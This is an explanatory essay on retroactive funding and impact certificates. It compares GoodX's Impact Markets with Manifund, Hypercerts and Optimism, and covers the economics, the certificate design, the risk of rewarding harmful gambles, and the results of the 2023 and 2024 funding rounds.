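# GoodX's Impact Markets and its counterparts: Manifund, Hypercerts and Optimism's retroactive funding

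## The idea of paying for results, and the four projects that tried it

Retroactive funding means paying for a project after its results are in, usually under a promise made beforehand. Most charitable funders instead read a proposal, estimate whether the plan will work, and pay before there are any results. Starting in 2022, a small team called GoodX (Dawn Drescher, Dony Christie and Matt Brooks) tried to build a market for retroactive funding, first under the name Impact Markets, then as AI Safety Impact Markets and finally as GiveWiki. Three other projects tried the same idea at about the same time: the funding platform Manifund, a technical standard called Hypercerts, and the funding rounds of the Optimism blockchain.

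A promise of later payment doesn't cover rent and materials now, so somebody else has to pay in the meantime. The scheme therefore has three parties, which Drescher and Brooks named when they announced GoodX's first contest. Alice Altruist wants to write a scientific paper. Ivan Investor gives her money early in return for shares in her impact certificate, which is a claim on a described piece of work that entitles its holder to a share of any retroactive payment for it. Ivan does the same with many other projects. If the paper turns out well, Alice and Ivan take it to Reto Retrofunder, a philanthropic buyer or "retro funder", who buys shares at a price all three accept. If it turns out badly, Reto pays nothing and Ivan loses his money. The price of the whole certificate is its valuation, so a buyer who pays $250 for half of one values it at $500.

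In *Impact Markets*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared the arrangement to venture capital and called Reto's role the "final oracular funder." Alexander says it appeals to Reto because a retro funder has an easier task, which is to see which projects worked, while a grantmaker has to predict which ones will, in fields where the grantmaker may have no training. Investors make the predictions instead and risk their own money on them.

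### The projects nobody can afford to check

GoodX had in mind independent researchers and brand-new charities, who often ask for sums so small that a foundation would spend more on checking the applicant than on the grant. Drescher (2023) wrote in *A Fresh FAQ on GiveWiki and Impact Markets Generally* that large funders generally refuse to do that, and so they ignore projects below a certain size. Drescher (2023) called this the long-tail problem in *The Retroactive Funding Landscape* and considered funding small projects at random. But the average small project isn't good enough to justify that, and unchecked money would attract fraudsters. So foundations make a few big grants to organizations with a track record and don't fund the rest, even the very good ones.

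Usually someone, such as a friend or a specialist in the same subfield, knows whether an applicant is any good. GoodX worked within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how money and time can do the most good. By Drescher's count in 2022, the movement had perhaps half a dozen funders that the team would trust to judge results. It had countless people who might invest. An applicant is far more likely to know a potential investor than one of those funders, and a promise of later payment gives the investor a reason to act on what they know about the applicant.

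### Testing the arithmetic

Drescher illustrated the gain with made-up numbers. A funder who pays in advance gives $10,000 each to 100 projects, $1m in all, and 10 of them succeed. If the funder instead pays only the 10 successful projects afterwards, at $80,000 each, the same results cost $800,000, which leaves $200,000 for other projects. Of each $80,000, the founders get $40,000 and the investors get $40,000.

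The funder's side of this adds up. The investors' side has a problem. Drescher's own illustrative figures were that a funder's picks succeed 10% of the time and a well-connected investor's 20%. But an investor who pays $10,000 per project and collects $40,000 per success needs one pick in four to succeed just to get the money back:

| Investors' success rate | Projects they must finance to get 10 successes | They pay | They receive | Result |
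|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | −$600,000 |
| 20% | 50 | $500,000 | $400,000 | −$100,000 |
| 25% | 40 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| 50% | 20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | +$200,000 |

At a 20% success rate, investors lose a fifth of their money, before counting the wait or the risk. To break even, they need at least $50,000 from each reward. If the reward stays at $80,000, that leaves the founders $30,000. If the reward rises to $100,000 and is still split evenly, the funder pays $1m for ten successes and has saved nothing. Drescher also thought that investors might get projects done for less than a funder could. At $8,000 per project, with the original $80,000 reward split evenly, a 20% success rate would exactly cover the investors' costs.

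More generally, suppose a project costs *c*, the funder's picks succeed with probability *p* and the investor's with probability *q*, and the investor holds a share *s* of a reward *R*. The funder comes out ahead if *R* is less than *c/p*, and the investor comes out ahead if *q × s × R* is more than *c*. Both can be true only if *s* is greater than *p/q*. If *p* is 10% and *q* is 20%, the investor has to hold more than half the certificate, so with an even split no value of *R* leaves both better off.

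Alexander's version of the example works because his investor holds the whole certificate. Malaria projects cost $1m each, and the funder's picks succeed 25% of the time while the investor's succeed 50% of the time. Each success therefore costs the funder $4m through ordinary grants and the investor $2m, so both gain if the funder buys a successful project's certificate for any price in between. The share the investor needs also explains why Drescher never expected these markets to suit safe projects. If the funder's picks succeed 90% of the time and the investor's 95%, the investor needs about 95% of the certificate to break even, and the founders might as well apply for a grant.

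The calculations so far leave out the cost of vetting, which may be most of the cost for very small projects. In *Toward Impact Markets*, the long 2022 essay that set out GoodX's plans, Drescher imagined a funder who spends a day assessing the team behind each proposed conference and is right about one in five. A funder who pays only for conferences that succeed could pay five times the usual grant, or ten times if assessing teams takes up half of all the evaluation work. But the tenfold figure holds only if a day of vetting costs as much as a grant, because for each success the funder avoids five grants and five days of vetting. That might be true for a blog post, but it plainly isn't for a large conference. Drescher hoped for a gain of one or two orders of magnitude for funders who back projects that are unlikely to succeed. That figure depends on multiplying factors like these, so it looks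 more like a best case for tiny projects than a general estimate.

Alexander worried instead about projects so obviously good that a foundation can already fund them at cost. In a market, the foundation would pay something closer to what the result is worth, and the difference would go to the founder or to whichever investor bought in first, who may have added nothing. Drescher replied that a funder should keep its true valuation secret, offer as little as possible, and raise the offer only if too few investors turn up. Where no price suits both sides, ordinary grants continue. This is a fair answer to the concern about the funder's budget, but it fits poorly with the rest of the design. Ivan pays Alice long before Reto names a price, so the promise of a later payment is worth less to him the more freely Reto can haggle.

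### Where the idea came from

The idea of the certificate comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who proposed in *Certificates of impact* (2014) that anyone who does something good may declare a certificate for it. People who use the system treat owning the certificate as equivalent to having done the deed, so a buyer should pay as much for it as for making the same thing happen. Christiano asked buyers to honor a certificate only if the people who did the work had issued it and no other certificate covered the same work. Attracting investors was one of many uses. They could finance a malaria vaccine, receive certificates as they would receive profits, and sell them to a philanthropist once the vaccine worked.

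Christiano also saw a weakness that GoodX would later encounter. With a single market price, everyone receives the same payment, including people whose work cost them very little or who would have done it anyway. His example was physicists who produce some cosmology as a by-product, then collect money from cosmology funders for research they would have done regardless. He expected the problem to be worst for early adopters, but guessed that the good work left undone for lack of reward mattered more. The following year, in *Certificates of impact*, Christiano and Grace (2015) offered to buy certificates for real money in a small trial called the Impact Purchase.

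The other early version of the idea came from cryptocurrency. In late July 2021, a group at Optimism worked with Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, to propose what they called retroactive public goods funding. The EA Forum's reference entry *Certificate of impact* describes a collective body, the Results Oracle, that would assess finished projects and reward the valuable ones. Christiano had left the judging to each buyer, whereas this plan gave it to one institution with a budget. GoodX's design drew on both proposals, with tradable certificates and a committed pot of money.

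### GoodX and its 2022 contest

In the introduction to its collected posts, *Impact Markets*, GoodX described its aim as a division of labor in which funders research what outcomes the world needs, charities produce them, and investors help the charities succeed. The team seems to have set itself up as a company rather than a charity, since its early money came as an investment and in 2023 Drescher still spoke of a "nonprofit branch" as something the team might found one day. The investment was recommended through the regranting program of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Regranting means giving chosen individuals a budget to make grants at their own discretion.

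*Toward Impact Markets* had warned that such a market could reward harmful gambles and recommended small, closed experiments first. The team's first experiment was a prize contest on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. Authors could submit posts from May and June 2022, and the team, with any other funders who joined, planned to spend about $10,000 on shares in the best ones. The judges would value each post by how "morally good, positive-sum, and non-risky" it was, and would cap that value based on what could have been expected of the post beforehand. Authors could share the proceeds with co-authors and editors, but they could not take money from investors in advance because the team feared securities law.

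That last rule left no role for Ivan, so the contest tested only the final step, judging and buying. The team had planned to use a tool that works out relative values from pairwise comparisons, but Drescher found that the comparisons only repeated numbers already in mind, and typed those into a spreadsheet instead. The judges averaged their scores. To turn scores into prices, they used the early budgets and output of Rethink Priorities, a research organization, to estimate what it would cost to commission a similar post. They offered to buy 20% of each chosen post because that share roughly used up the budget, which implies a combined valuation of around $50,000.

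Impact Markets' *Summer 2022 EA Forum Contest* reported 20 valid entries and listed nine posts that the team had decided to reward, on subjects from newborn health to plant-based meat factories. Most authors accepted the team's offers. This surprised the team, because in its earlier experience authors had valued their work too highly to sell at such prices. One author negotiated a higher price. The judges left out one post because they suspected it might do slightly more harm than good.

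The team had expected about 40% of entries to be newly written, but only 3 of the 20 were. The other 17 posts already existed, so paying for them could not have caused them to be written, the same problem as in Christiano's example of the physicists. Before the results came out, Alexander had also remarked that retroactive payment without investors amounts to a prize, and at best gets a few people to do cheap things they might have done anyway. Drescher concluded that early investment was essential, partly because it is evidence of need: people don't sell shares cheaply to an investor if they can do the project without the money. That conclusion is sensible, but a contest without investors couldn't confirm it. A deadline that excluded older posts would also have solved part of the problem.

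### The other three

Manifund grew out of Manifold, a company whose users bet on future events. One of its founders writes in *What happened to impact markets* that it started as a side project to let traders give their winnings to charity, with $500,000 from the Future Fund, and then became a platform with the explicit mandate to "make impact markets happen."

Hypercerts is a shared format for impact certificates. It began at Protocol Labs, a company that develops decentralized internet technology, and David Dalrymple wrote the standard. From 2022, GoodX planned to make its own certificates compatible with it.

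Optimism runs a blockchain built on top of Ethereum and pays people for work that has already helped its ecosystem. As Drescher understood it in 2023, the money went to the people who did the work, with no investors in between.

The groups were in contact from early on. GoodX and Manifold both received money through the Future Fund, and Impact Markets split the shares from the 2022 contest evenly with Austin Chen of Manifold. Alexander promised at least $20,000 for the first certificate round with Manifold. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact market mini grants results* reports that 18 projects found investors.

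| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2014 | Christiano proposes certificates of impact |
| July 2021 | Optimism and Buterin propose retroactive public goods funding |
| About April 2022 | The Future Fund approves $500,000 for Manifold's charity project |
| May 2022 | GoodX launches the first version of its platform |
| May–September 2022 | GoodX runs its EA Forum contest and makes most of its offers |
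| 2022 | Dalrymple and Protocol Labs work on the hypercert standard |
| March 2023 | Astral Codex Ten and Manifold start their first certificate round |
| April 2023 | GoodX explains why it has shelved certificates in favor of scoring donors |
| Mid-2023 | Manifund takes up regranting |

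## What is sold: GoodX's certificate and the hypercert

When Ivan Investor bought part of Alice's certificate, GoodX meant him to get only his share of any later payment, which it called a "right to retroactive funding." He wouldn't own the copyright or any of Alice's moral credit. Christiano's certificate gives its owner much more, because the owner counts as having done the deed. Drescher stopped using the phrase "moral credit" because people read conflicting metaphysical ideas into it. GoodX compared its certificate to an agreement among six people who write an article together to split the money if it wins a prize, which they can make without a theory of credit.

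### Work that nobody can sell twice

This narrow right is worth little if buyers can't tell what work it covers. A certificate to "cure malaria in Senegal" would fail on GoodX's market because a buyer couldn't tell what the charity would do or who else might claim the result. GoodX's model certificate covers the distribution of 5 million insecticide-treated bednets in Senegal's Matam region between January 1 and April 1, 2023. The issuing charity owns 60% and its partner, Concern Universal, owns 40%. Concern Universal's paid staff carry out the census, the distribution and the follow-up surveys, and their work contracts waive any claim. The issuer says it knows of nobody else with a legitimate claim. A charity could sell hundreds of certificates from the same template.

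The detail is mainly meant to prevent double selling. In *Toward Impact Markets*, Drescher gave the example of someone selling the same event twice, first as "A fundraiser for Rethink Priorities" and later as "A fundraiser at a vertical farming expo." The plan was for independent auditors to publish every certificate they had checked, so that a second sale would at least lack an audit. But issuers would pay the auditors, and Drescher hadn't worked out how to stop the two from colluding.

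Even a precisely worded certificate can leave it unclear who owns the result, so GoodX wanted certificates to come only from the people who jointly held the legal rights to whatever produced the impact. This rule is easy to apply to a paper, which has authors, but harder to apply to Drescher's example of Eve, who hands out 1,000 vegan leaflets at Barbican Station in London. Some of the people she persuades may start leafleting too and want to sell their own certificates. Eve keeps back 10% of hers to appease them, which may be far too little. Drescher rated her certificate as middling, and the difficulty of settling ownership helps explain why GoodX started with forum posts.

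Drescher saw two drawbacks to this approach. Charities with vague outputs, such as a closer community, would find it harder to raise money than charities that produce papers or bednets. People who give authors useful comments but get no share might keep their ideas for their own papers.

GoodX's guiding metaphor for a certificate was a bottle of wine, which can change hands many times until an owner drinks it. Likewise, an owner could "consume" a certificate, which would prove they would never resell it and might entitle them to a tax receipt. GoodX also hoped US regulators would treat certificates as consumer goods, like wine, and not as securities.

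### The six fields of a hypercert

Dalrymple's hypercert covers much of the same ground with a standard form. The Hypercerts Foundation (2023), which now looks after the format, defined six fields in a draft whitepaper. GoodX's bednet example would fit into them roughly like this:

| Field | What goes in it | The bednet example |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | Everyone who claims to have done the work, or to be going to do it | The charity and Concern Universal |
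| Scope of work | Tags for what the work includes and excludes | Distributing 5 million bednets in Matam |
| Time of work | Start and end dates | January 1 to April 1, 2023 |
| Scope of impact | Tags for which effects the hypercert covers | All |
| Time of impact | The period in which those effects occur | From January 1, 2023, with no end date |
| Rights | What owners may do or receive | A share of retroactive funding, and public display of support |

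The 60/40 split isn't in any of the fields. A hypercert consists of tokens on a blockchain, each representing a fraction of it, and the fractions add up to 100%. The staff's waiver has no field of its own either, though issuers can add extra fields.

Each of the two scope fields covers "everything" when empty, and an issuer narrows it with tags joined by "and" and "not." Someone who protects trees could issue one hypercert for the effect on atmospheric carbon dioxide and another for all effects except that one, then sell the first to a buyer of carbon credits and the second to a funder of biodiversity. The format doesn't allow issuers to exclude negative effects.

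A hypercert has no field for the size of the impact. An issuer might record that they protected 200 trees, and evaluators separately estimate how much carbon dioxide this removed. The issuer might estimate 5 tons, and an auditor who finds that some trees are sick might estimate 4. GoodX wanted the issuer to argue for the project's value in or alongside the certificate. The hypercert format seems better on this point, because a seller's estimate of their own impact is weak evidence and later evaluators can correct it without changing the record of the work.

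### Splitting, merging and overlaps

The whitepaper's main example is IPFS, Protocol Labs' system for storing and sharing files. A contributor issues one hypercert for work on IPFS from October to December 2013 and another for January to March 2014. Both have the same contributor and scope, but their dates don't overlap, so no work is in both. Five of these quarterly hypercerts cover all the work that went into version 0.1. The owner can merge them into a single hypercert for IPFS 0.1, which buyers will probably understand better than five quarterly ones. The owner can then split the merged hypercert by type of work, into one for the invention of IPFS and one for the software that implemented it.

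Splitting a hypercert along a field, such as its dates, is different from selling a fraction of it. If Alice and Bob each own half of a hypercert and Alice splits her half by date, she gets half of the earlier period and half of the later one, while Bob's half stays as it was. An owner can merge two hypercerts only if she owns the same fraction of both. Owners can also retire a hypercert, which works like GoodX's consumption, but nobody can withdraw the claim itself.

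No hypercert may cover work and impact that another already covers, but the software doesn't enforce this rule. Someone could issue a hypercert for "IPFS" on one blockchain and a hypercert for a web link to the IPFS code on another, with the same contributor and dates. The Hypercerts Foundation planned search tools to find such pairs and expected evaluators to sort them out. The six fields make duplicates easier to find, but a buyer still depends on somebody checking, just as GoodX's buyers depend on its auditors.

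### Shared conferences, separate software

The people behind the two designs knew each other's work. In November 2021, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt gave a talk he had prepared with GoodX on impact certificates at Funding the Commons, a conference series organized by Protocol Labs. Dalrymple first presented hypercerts at the same series in March 2022, according to the Hypercerts Foundation. Because GoodX was using Dalrymple's standard, it planned to let issuers attach extras such as "bragging rights" to a certificate, although its intended funders didn't care about them.

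In October 2022 both groups went to Schelling Point, a conference in Bogotá hosted by Gitcoin, which makes grants to open-source software projects. Dony Christie of GoodX led a workshop on impact markets, and Holke Brammer, who ran the hypercerts team at Protocol Labs, gave a talk. At least 500 people seem to have attended, and about a dozen cryptocurrency startups were working on funding for public goods. Brammer's team hoped to pass a security audit that year and to run its first funding round, for open-source software, in the second quarter of 2023.

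GoodX wanted a market with rules about what retro funders should reward, while Protocol Labs described hypercerts as a "data layer" that would work equally well with auctions, public votes or expert panels. GoodX had built a trial auction on an Ethereum test network, but the auction couldn't divide a certificate among several owners. The platform GoodX launched was an ordinary website and database, though in March 2022 the team still expected to eventually move to a blockchain.

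Hypercerts did reach users. A small team began writing the software in late 2022, and the new foundation, funded partly by Protocol Labs, took it over. On March 28, 2023, Malekar, Cervone and Brammer (2023) announced in *Hypercerts* that every project in the Core Round of Gitcoin's latest grants round could create a hypercert. Anyone who had given a project more than $1 could claim a piece of its hypercert. Carl Cervone later turned to measuring the results of Optimism's rounds.

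These donors weren't investors in GoodX's sense, however, because at its launch the Hypercerts Foundation limited each token to a single transfer, from the project to a supporter. Under that rule Ivan could never sell his share to Reto, so his share was closer to a public receipt for a donation. The whitepaper describes transferable hypercerts that a retro funder could buy from early backers, but the first version didn't allow such resales.

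Nine days after the Gitcoin announcement, GoodX explained that it had dropped certificates, so the planned compatibility seems never to have become a working feature. Drescher gave three reasons:

- Founders didn't want to issue them. They had to describe their plans in detail, list all contributors and promise never to issue an overlapping certificate, and few would do so without a strong promise of funding.
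- In the US, only accredited investors, who qualify by wealth or expertise, could legally trade them. Sorting out the law for that one country could cost more than $100,000 in legal fees and still fail.
- After months of outreach, GoodX had found only two interested funders. One was Scott Alexander, and both lost most of their money because it was tied to the Future Fund.

The first reason counts against the design itself, because exact wording protects buyers but makes founders do the paperwork long before any buyer appears. Founders might well have done it if a large pool of funding had been guaranteed, so the third reason probably explains much of the first. The legal problem would have remained even with that funding.

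### Gambles that are likely to do harm

Some critics thought GoodX shouldn't launch such a market at all. In *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022), Ofer Givoli and Cotton-Barratt, the researcher who had worked with GoodX on the 2021 talk, pointed out that a certificate can't be worth less than zero. Investors therefore lose only what they paid for it, whether the project does great harm or has no effect.

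Suppose that a project costs $50,000 and that we can put a dollar value on its effects:

| Outcome | Chance | Effect on the world | Value of the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works | 10% | +$1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| It backfires | 90% | −$500,000 | $0 |
| Average | | −$350,000 | $100,000 |

On average the project does $350,000 of harm, but an investor who pays the $50,000 and owns the whole certificate can expect to get back $100,000. The investor can therefore expect a profit even while knowing that the project is a bad idea. As one commenter on the post noted, betting against the certificate doesn't help, because $100,000 is the correct price and anyone who bets on a lower one will lose money on average.

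Drescher called this problem the "distribution mismatch." Givoli and Cotton-Barratt were most worried about fields like AI and virology, where a project can do enormous harm by accident. They added that careful funders can't lower the price, because it depends on the most generous buyer who might turn up later. In ordinary grantmaking, too, a single enthusiastic funder can pay for a bad project. A market makes this problem worse, because the funder sees only the lucky projects and may forget how reckless they looked at the start.

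### Attributed impact

GoodX's main answer was to have funders pay for attributed impact, which is the lower of two estimates: the good that people could have expected from a project when its founders decided to do it, and the good they expect from it now. Drescher compared this to judging a doctor who treats a mild headache with a drug that kills 99% of patients. The doctor acted wrongly even if this patient survives. In the example above, the first estimate is −$350,000, so a funder who follows the rule pays nothing even if the project works. The investor knows this in advance and doesn't invest.

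The full definition also requires the estimate to cover all public goods, so a charity that protects predators has to count what happens to their prey. The estimate must also compare the project with what an outsider who knew nothing about the people involved would have expected. Otherwise, a hacker who attacks a network every week could skip one week and sell that as impact.

The rule works only if investors expect every rich buyer to follow it. In the example, the investor breaks even if there is a 50% chance that some funder will ignore the rule and pay the full $1m for a success. If the project costs only $10,000, a 10% chance is enough. Drescher replied that few investors would put much money into a project in the hope that a new buyer would appear. That seems right for a market as small as GoodX's, but less so for one where retro funders spend billions.

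GoodX's own contest also showed how easily the rule can be overlooked. Drescher and Brooks mentioned attributed impact in their announcement under "Other less important details." Givoli complained that readers would conclude that funders simply buy results they like. Drescher answered that hardly anyone read the team's long explanations, and that grocery shopping would be terrible if customers had to understand the supply chain first. His answer is a good reason to keep contest rules short, but it also rather supports Givoli's point that the simple version of the idea will spread instead of the safe one.

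If funders take the cap literally, it also penalizes good projects that are unlikely to succeed. Take a harmless project that costs $10,000 and has a 10% chance of doing $500,000 of good. Its expected value beforehand is $50,000, five times its cost. Under the cap, a funder pays at most $50,000 for a success, so an investor who agrees with the 10% estimate expects to get back $5,000. An investor who rightly puts the chance at 20% only breaks even. These are the projects that GoodX most wanted investors to find. Funders could avoid this problem by using the beforehand estimate only to reject harmful gambles and then paying for results in full, but that isn't how GoodX defined the rule.

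### Deposits and insurance

A commenter, Harsimony, proposed that participants put down a deposit, which the funder would destroy if the project turned out harmful. In the example, a deposit of about $55,600 would wipe out the investor's expected profit, even though the possible harm is $500,000. Deposits can therefore work well against projects that usually fail, but they work badly against rare disasters. If a $50,000 project has a 99% chance of earning $1m and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the deposit would have to be $94m. Drescher had already considered collateral and concluded that no realistic amount could cover the end of civilization, although requiring it might deter some people.

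Somebody also has to set the deposit in advance, which brings back the early vetting that the market was supposed to make unnecessary. Other commenters therefore suggested compulsory insurance. The insurer would estimate the risk and pay for whatever harm a trusted board found afterwards. In the example, the premium would have to be at least $450,000, and nobody would start the project. Drescher preferred insurance to GoodX's earlier ideas for betting against certificates. But an insurer can't pay out more than it has, so the worst disasters would not be covered.

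### The power to remove a certificate

In practice, GoodX's safeguard was control of its own website. The team could hide or delete any certificate, or shut down the site. It limited the first contest to posts on a moderated forum, and it offered Givoli and Cotton-Barratt seats on a curation committee. Givoli wanted GoodX to exclude posts on AI and biological risks as well, since a post can spread dangerous information. GoodX thought this excessive, because other forum prizes had taken fewer precautions and nothing terrible had happened. After the switch to GiveWiki, the team still reviewed every project and removed those that seemed harmful.

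This was probably enough for a contest with a budget of $10,000, but it doesn't help if somebody copies the idea and runs it carelessly. GoodX answered that anyone with money and a large Twitter following could already offer rewards for dangerous work, and that a strict platform would send such people elsewhere. Givoli replied that the danger also came from ordinary participants, who would respond to bad incentives on a market that hadn't existed before. His argument is stronger if the market grows, but the danger remained hypothetical at the size GoodX's own market reached.

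Hypercerts can't be shut off in a comparable way, because anyone can issue one and nobody can withdraw the claim. The Hypercerts Foundation accepted the objection, citing Givoli and Cotton-Barratt, and advised against retroactive funding wherever a project could do significant harm, since an open system can't fine anyone afterwards. One suggestion after the Bogotá conference was that philanthropic funders should promise never to pay retroactively for work in certain fields, such as research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Such a promise binds only the funders who make it, and a single other buyer could still make the gamble worthwhile.

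## Who pays first: Manifund's investors and GiveWiki's donors

GoodX's 2022 contest left out early investors. Scott Alexander wanted to include them in his next round of ACX Grants, and that year he discussed the design problems in a post on Astral Codex Ten. He linked to GoodX's prototype as the simplest version of the idea, and Drescher replied point by point. They agreed that founders should sell certificates in shares and that the first investors would be ordinary people, since venture capital firms probably wouldn't invest for a while.

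Alexander and Drescher disagreed about what happens when a funder promises a fixed amount of money. Alexander worried that if investors put $10m into projects competing for $1m in rewards, they would get back a tenth of their money on average, however good the projects were. Drescher thought investors would care much more about what the funder was likely to value than about how much other people had invested.

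The law was a bigger obstacle. Alexander's lawyer told him that impact certificates are unregistered securities, which Americans may sell to accredited investors (roughly, people who earn more than $200,000 a year). GoodX was still hoping that regulators would treat certificates like bottles of wine. Manifold accepted this advice and let in only accredited investors. Rachel Weinberg and one of Manifold's founders built the first version of the Manifund site in less than two weeks, according to *What happened to impact markets*.

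### An auction for shares

Alexander had also worried about half-funded projects. If a medicine factory costs $500,000 and investors buy only $400,000 of shares, nobody gets a factory. And if founders sell shares at cost, whoever clicks first gets the bargain. Manifund's auction deals with both problems. In an example from Manifund's *Impact certificates*, a research team needs at least $5,000 for a model that forecasts pandemics, and four investors make offers:

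| Offer | Highest valuation the investor accepts | Share received |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10,000 | 16.7% |
| $3,000 | $8,000 | 50% |
| $2,000 | $6,000 | 33.3% |
| $3,000 | $5,000 | None |

Manifund goes down the list until the whole certificate is sold, and everyone who gets shares pays the price in the lowest successful offer. Here the valuation is $6,000, so the team receives $1,000 more than it needed but keeps no shares. If the offers had totalled less than $5,000, the project would have failed and nobody would have paid.

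### The 2023 forecasting round

For the first round, Alexander said he would spend between $20,000 and $40,000 on projects related to forecasting. Investors backed 18 of them. Six months later, five judges, including Alexander and Austin Chen of Manifold, valued each project, and Alexander offered to buy the certificates at the median valuation.

At those prices, 17 of the 18 projects lost money for their investors. The exception was a course on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. Alexander and Chen then decided they had undervalued two other projects and raised their own offers by $10,000 in total, which made both profitable. These were OPTIC, a forecasting tournament for college students, and Manifolio, a tool that calculates how much to bet on Manifold.

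| Project | Final valuation | Investors paid | Investors were due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland course | $7,500 | $300 for 100% | $7,500 |
| OPTIC (largest investor only) | $9,200 | $3,306 for 66% | $6,072 |
| Manifolio | $9,200 | $4,000 for 75% | $6,900 |
| Study of long-run forecasts | $2,000 | $3,000 for almost 100% | $2,000 |

Chen was a judge and a buyer, and he had also invested in Manifolio. Alexander allowed this because it was a test and Chen was giving away more than he could gain.

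Altogether, investors paid $33,220 for work that the judges valued at $21,125, or $31,125 with the higher offers. Some founders had kept shares, so the investors' part of the $31,125 was at most about $26,800, and they lost around a fifth of their money.

Chen thought one project distorted the result. Investors had put $8,000 into subsidizing bets on the prediction market Polymarket, more than into any other project, but about $7,400 of it came from a relative of the founder. Chen reasonably argued that this was more like a founder keeping shares than an outsider choosing a project. Excluding that money, investors roughly broke even, though only because Alexander and Chen had raised their offers.

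Alexander was also right to worry about the fixed pot. The prices investors paid implied a total value of $45,000 for all the certificates, but he had told them he wouldn't spend more than $40,000. Drescher was probably right that investors think mostly about individual projects, but investors who do so can collectively overpay.

### Four out of ten

Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10. The mechanism worked, in that projects got money, some were good, and nobody found a loophole that forced him to pay without limit. But he and Chen disagreed with many of the investors' choices, which he called "pretty damning" because the investors were supposed to find projects that the final buyers would like. The judges couldn't see what the Polymarket subsidies added to the many real-money bets already made there. The founder of the Base Rate Times, a site that presents prediction markets like a newspaper,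 wanted a valuation of $20,000, got no offers, and built it with his own money. The judges later valued it at $6,000. An ordinary grant could have covered his costs.

One reader suggested that the judges write a short first impression of every project before the auction, which might have saved the $8,000. Alexander replied that for the 500 or so applications in his previous ordinary round, this would have taken longer than judging them the usual way. He hoped that a real market would have many buyers, so that investors wouldn't need to study one person's taste. With a single buyer, though, much of an investor's work is guessing what the buyer already knows.

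The judges also had to guess at the value of the Maryland course, because nobody could yet know what its students would do. Its teacher, Max Morawski, had expected about 10 students and got 60. Alexander tried to estimate how many of them would go on to donate or work for good causes, and valued the course at perhaps $100,000. He didn't trust the figure, and most judges chose between $5,000 and $10,000. Morawski had sold the whole certificate for $300, so the investor was due all of the $7,500. Alexander offered to look at covering some of Morawski's other expenses.

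Some failures were easier to judge. One researcher raised $540 and delivered none of the code, data or paper he had promised. He later wrote that he had overestimated how much of his time the money could buy.

### Devansh Mehta's certificate

In the 2023 round, Devansh Mehta sold investors a certificate for his project, which was using hypercerts to build an impact market for investigative journalism in India. He already had a fellowship from the Ethereum Foundation and money from Gitcoin's grants program.

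Four of the five judges recommended fairly small payments. Alexander doubted that the project needed a blockchain, and thought it would be hard to run such a market in India when he and Chen had struggled to start a much simpler one among their own readers. The fifth judge, Marcus Abramovitch, then the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, recommended $50,000. The median recommendation was $1,000.

Chen thought $50,000 was absurd for what he described as design sketches and some connecting code. Abramovitch said the project had a 5–10% chance of being worth more than $1m, and Chen conceded that "5% chance of $1m" sounded fairly reasonable. The rules also allowed judges to value the project this way, since they were supposed to consider what an unfinished project's current state suggested about its future.

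The average of the five recommendations would have been at least $10,000. A median stops one eccentric judge from spending the whole budget, but it is a poor way to price a project with a small chance of an enormous result. Most judges will expect such a project to fail, and the median does not reflect how much the others think it could be worth.

Alexander felt that the round had failed Mehta, because the judges had ended up making the kind of prediction that certificates were supposed to spare them. He let Mehta and his main investor choose between taking the $1,000 and keeping the certificate to sell after the project ended, for anything from nothing to $10,000. The cap removes most of the upside of waiting. If only a huge success would earn the full $10,000, and the chance of one is 5–10%, as Abramovitch estimated, waiting is worth $500 to $1,000, so even he should have advised them to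 take the money.

### The 2024 round

Manifund rated its 2023 work on certificates 7 out of 10. In its review of that year, it called retro funders the hardest of the three parties to recruit. For its next big market, it had five retro funders but was short of investors. The funders were the Animal Welfare Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund and Alexander's own grants round of the following year. Together they gave away between $5m and $33m a year.

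The market was for people whose applications for an ordinary grant Alexander had turned down. He had funded about a tenth of the 351 proposals he received. Around 140 of the others qualified for the market and expressed interest, and a little over 50 were listed on the site. Manifund's review of early 2024 reports that 12 reached their minimum funding, raising about $50,000 at a combined valuation of about $200,000, so investors bought roughly a quarter of the shares. The 12 included a project to turn a hybrid car into a wood-chipping generator and, according to Manifold, the first year of a group called AI Safety Tokyo.

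Anyone could now invest, accredited or not, but could use the profits only for charitable donations. In return, US investors could deduct their investment as a donation to Manifund, a registered charity. This avoided most of the legal trouble, but it left Ivan Investor, who wanted to make money, with no reason to invest. The remaining investors were donors who hoped to have more to donate later.

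The other new rule concerned harmful gambles. Alexander didn't want to judge AI safety projects himself, partly because of conflicts of interest, so he expected more of them on the market. In *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)* he said that he and Manifund would remove any project that risked severe harm, and would encourage retro funders not to reward projects that had looked dangerous beforehand. GoodX's attributed impact is similar, but it also caps rewards for harmless long shots.

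Halfway through, Manifund saw that too few people were investing. It gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest, and the donor who paid for this gave one of them another $5,000 for his thoughtful comments. The total of $17,000 was perhaps a third of everything raised. The volunteers mostly enjoyed investing and wrote useful comments, but many found the valuations and the auction extremely confusing, and some strongly disliked being asked to seek a profit.

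Investors had good reasons to stay away. Alexander had already had the chance to fund these projects at cost and had declined, so investors were betting that he or another funder would change their mind. This time, there was also no fixed pot of money. Manifund wrote on its page for the round that the funders had "expressed interest" in giving prizes. Alexander promised to treat certificates and new applications equally, but warned that good new applications might win, and that he wouldn't buy any certificate he valued at less than half its starting price.

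The payments were due in 2025, but that year, in *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds*, Alexander was still asking readers how to judge the projects. The funders had agreed to treat each one like a grant application that was certain to succeed. He found this "meaningless/underspecified," since a finished project has a track record that a new application lacks. He considered asking experts what the results were worth, or somehow tricking them into thinking each project was a new charity. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the next ACX Grants round funded 42 of 654 applicants. There seems to be no public record of whether any of the five funders bought a 2024 certificate, or at what price.

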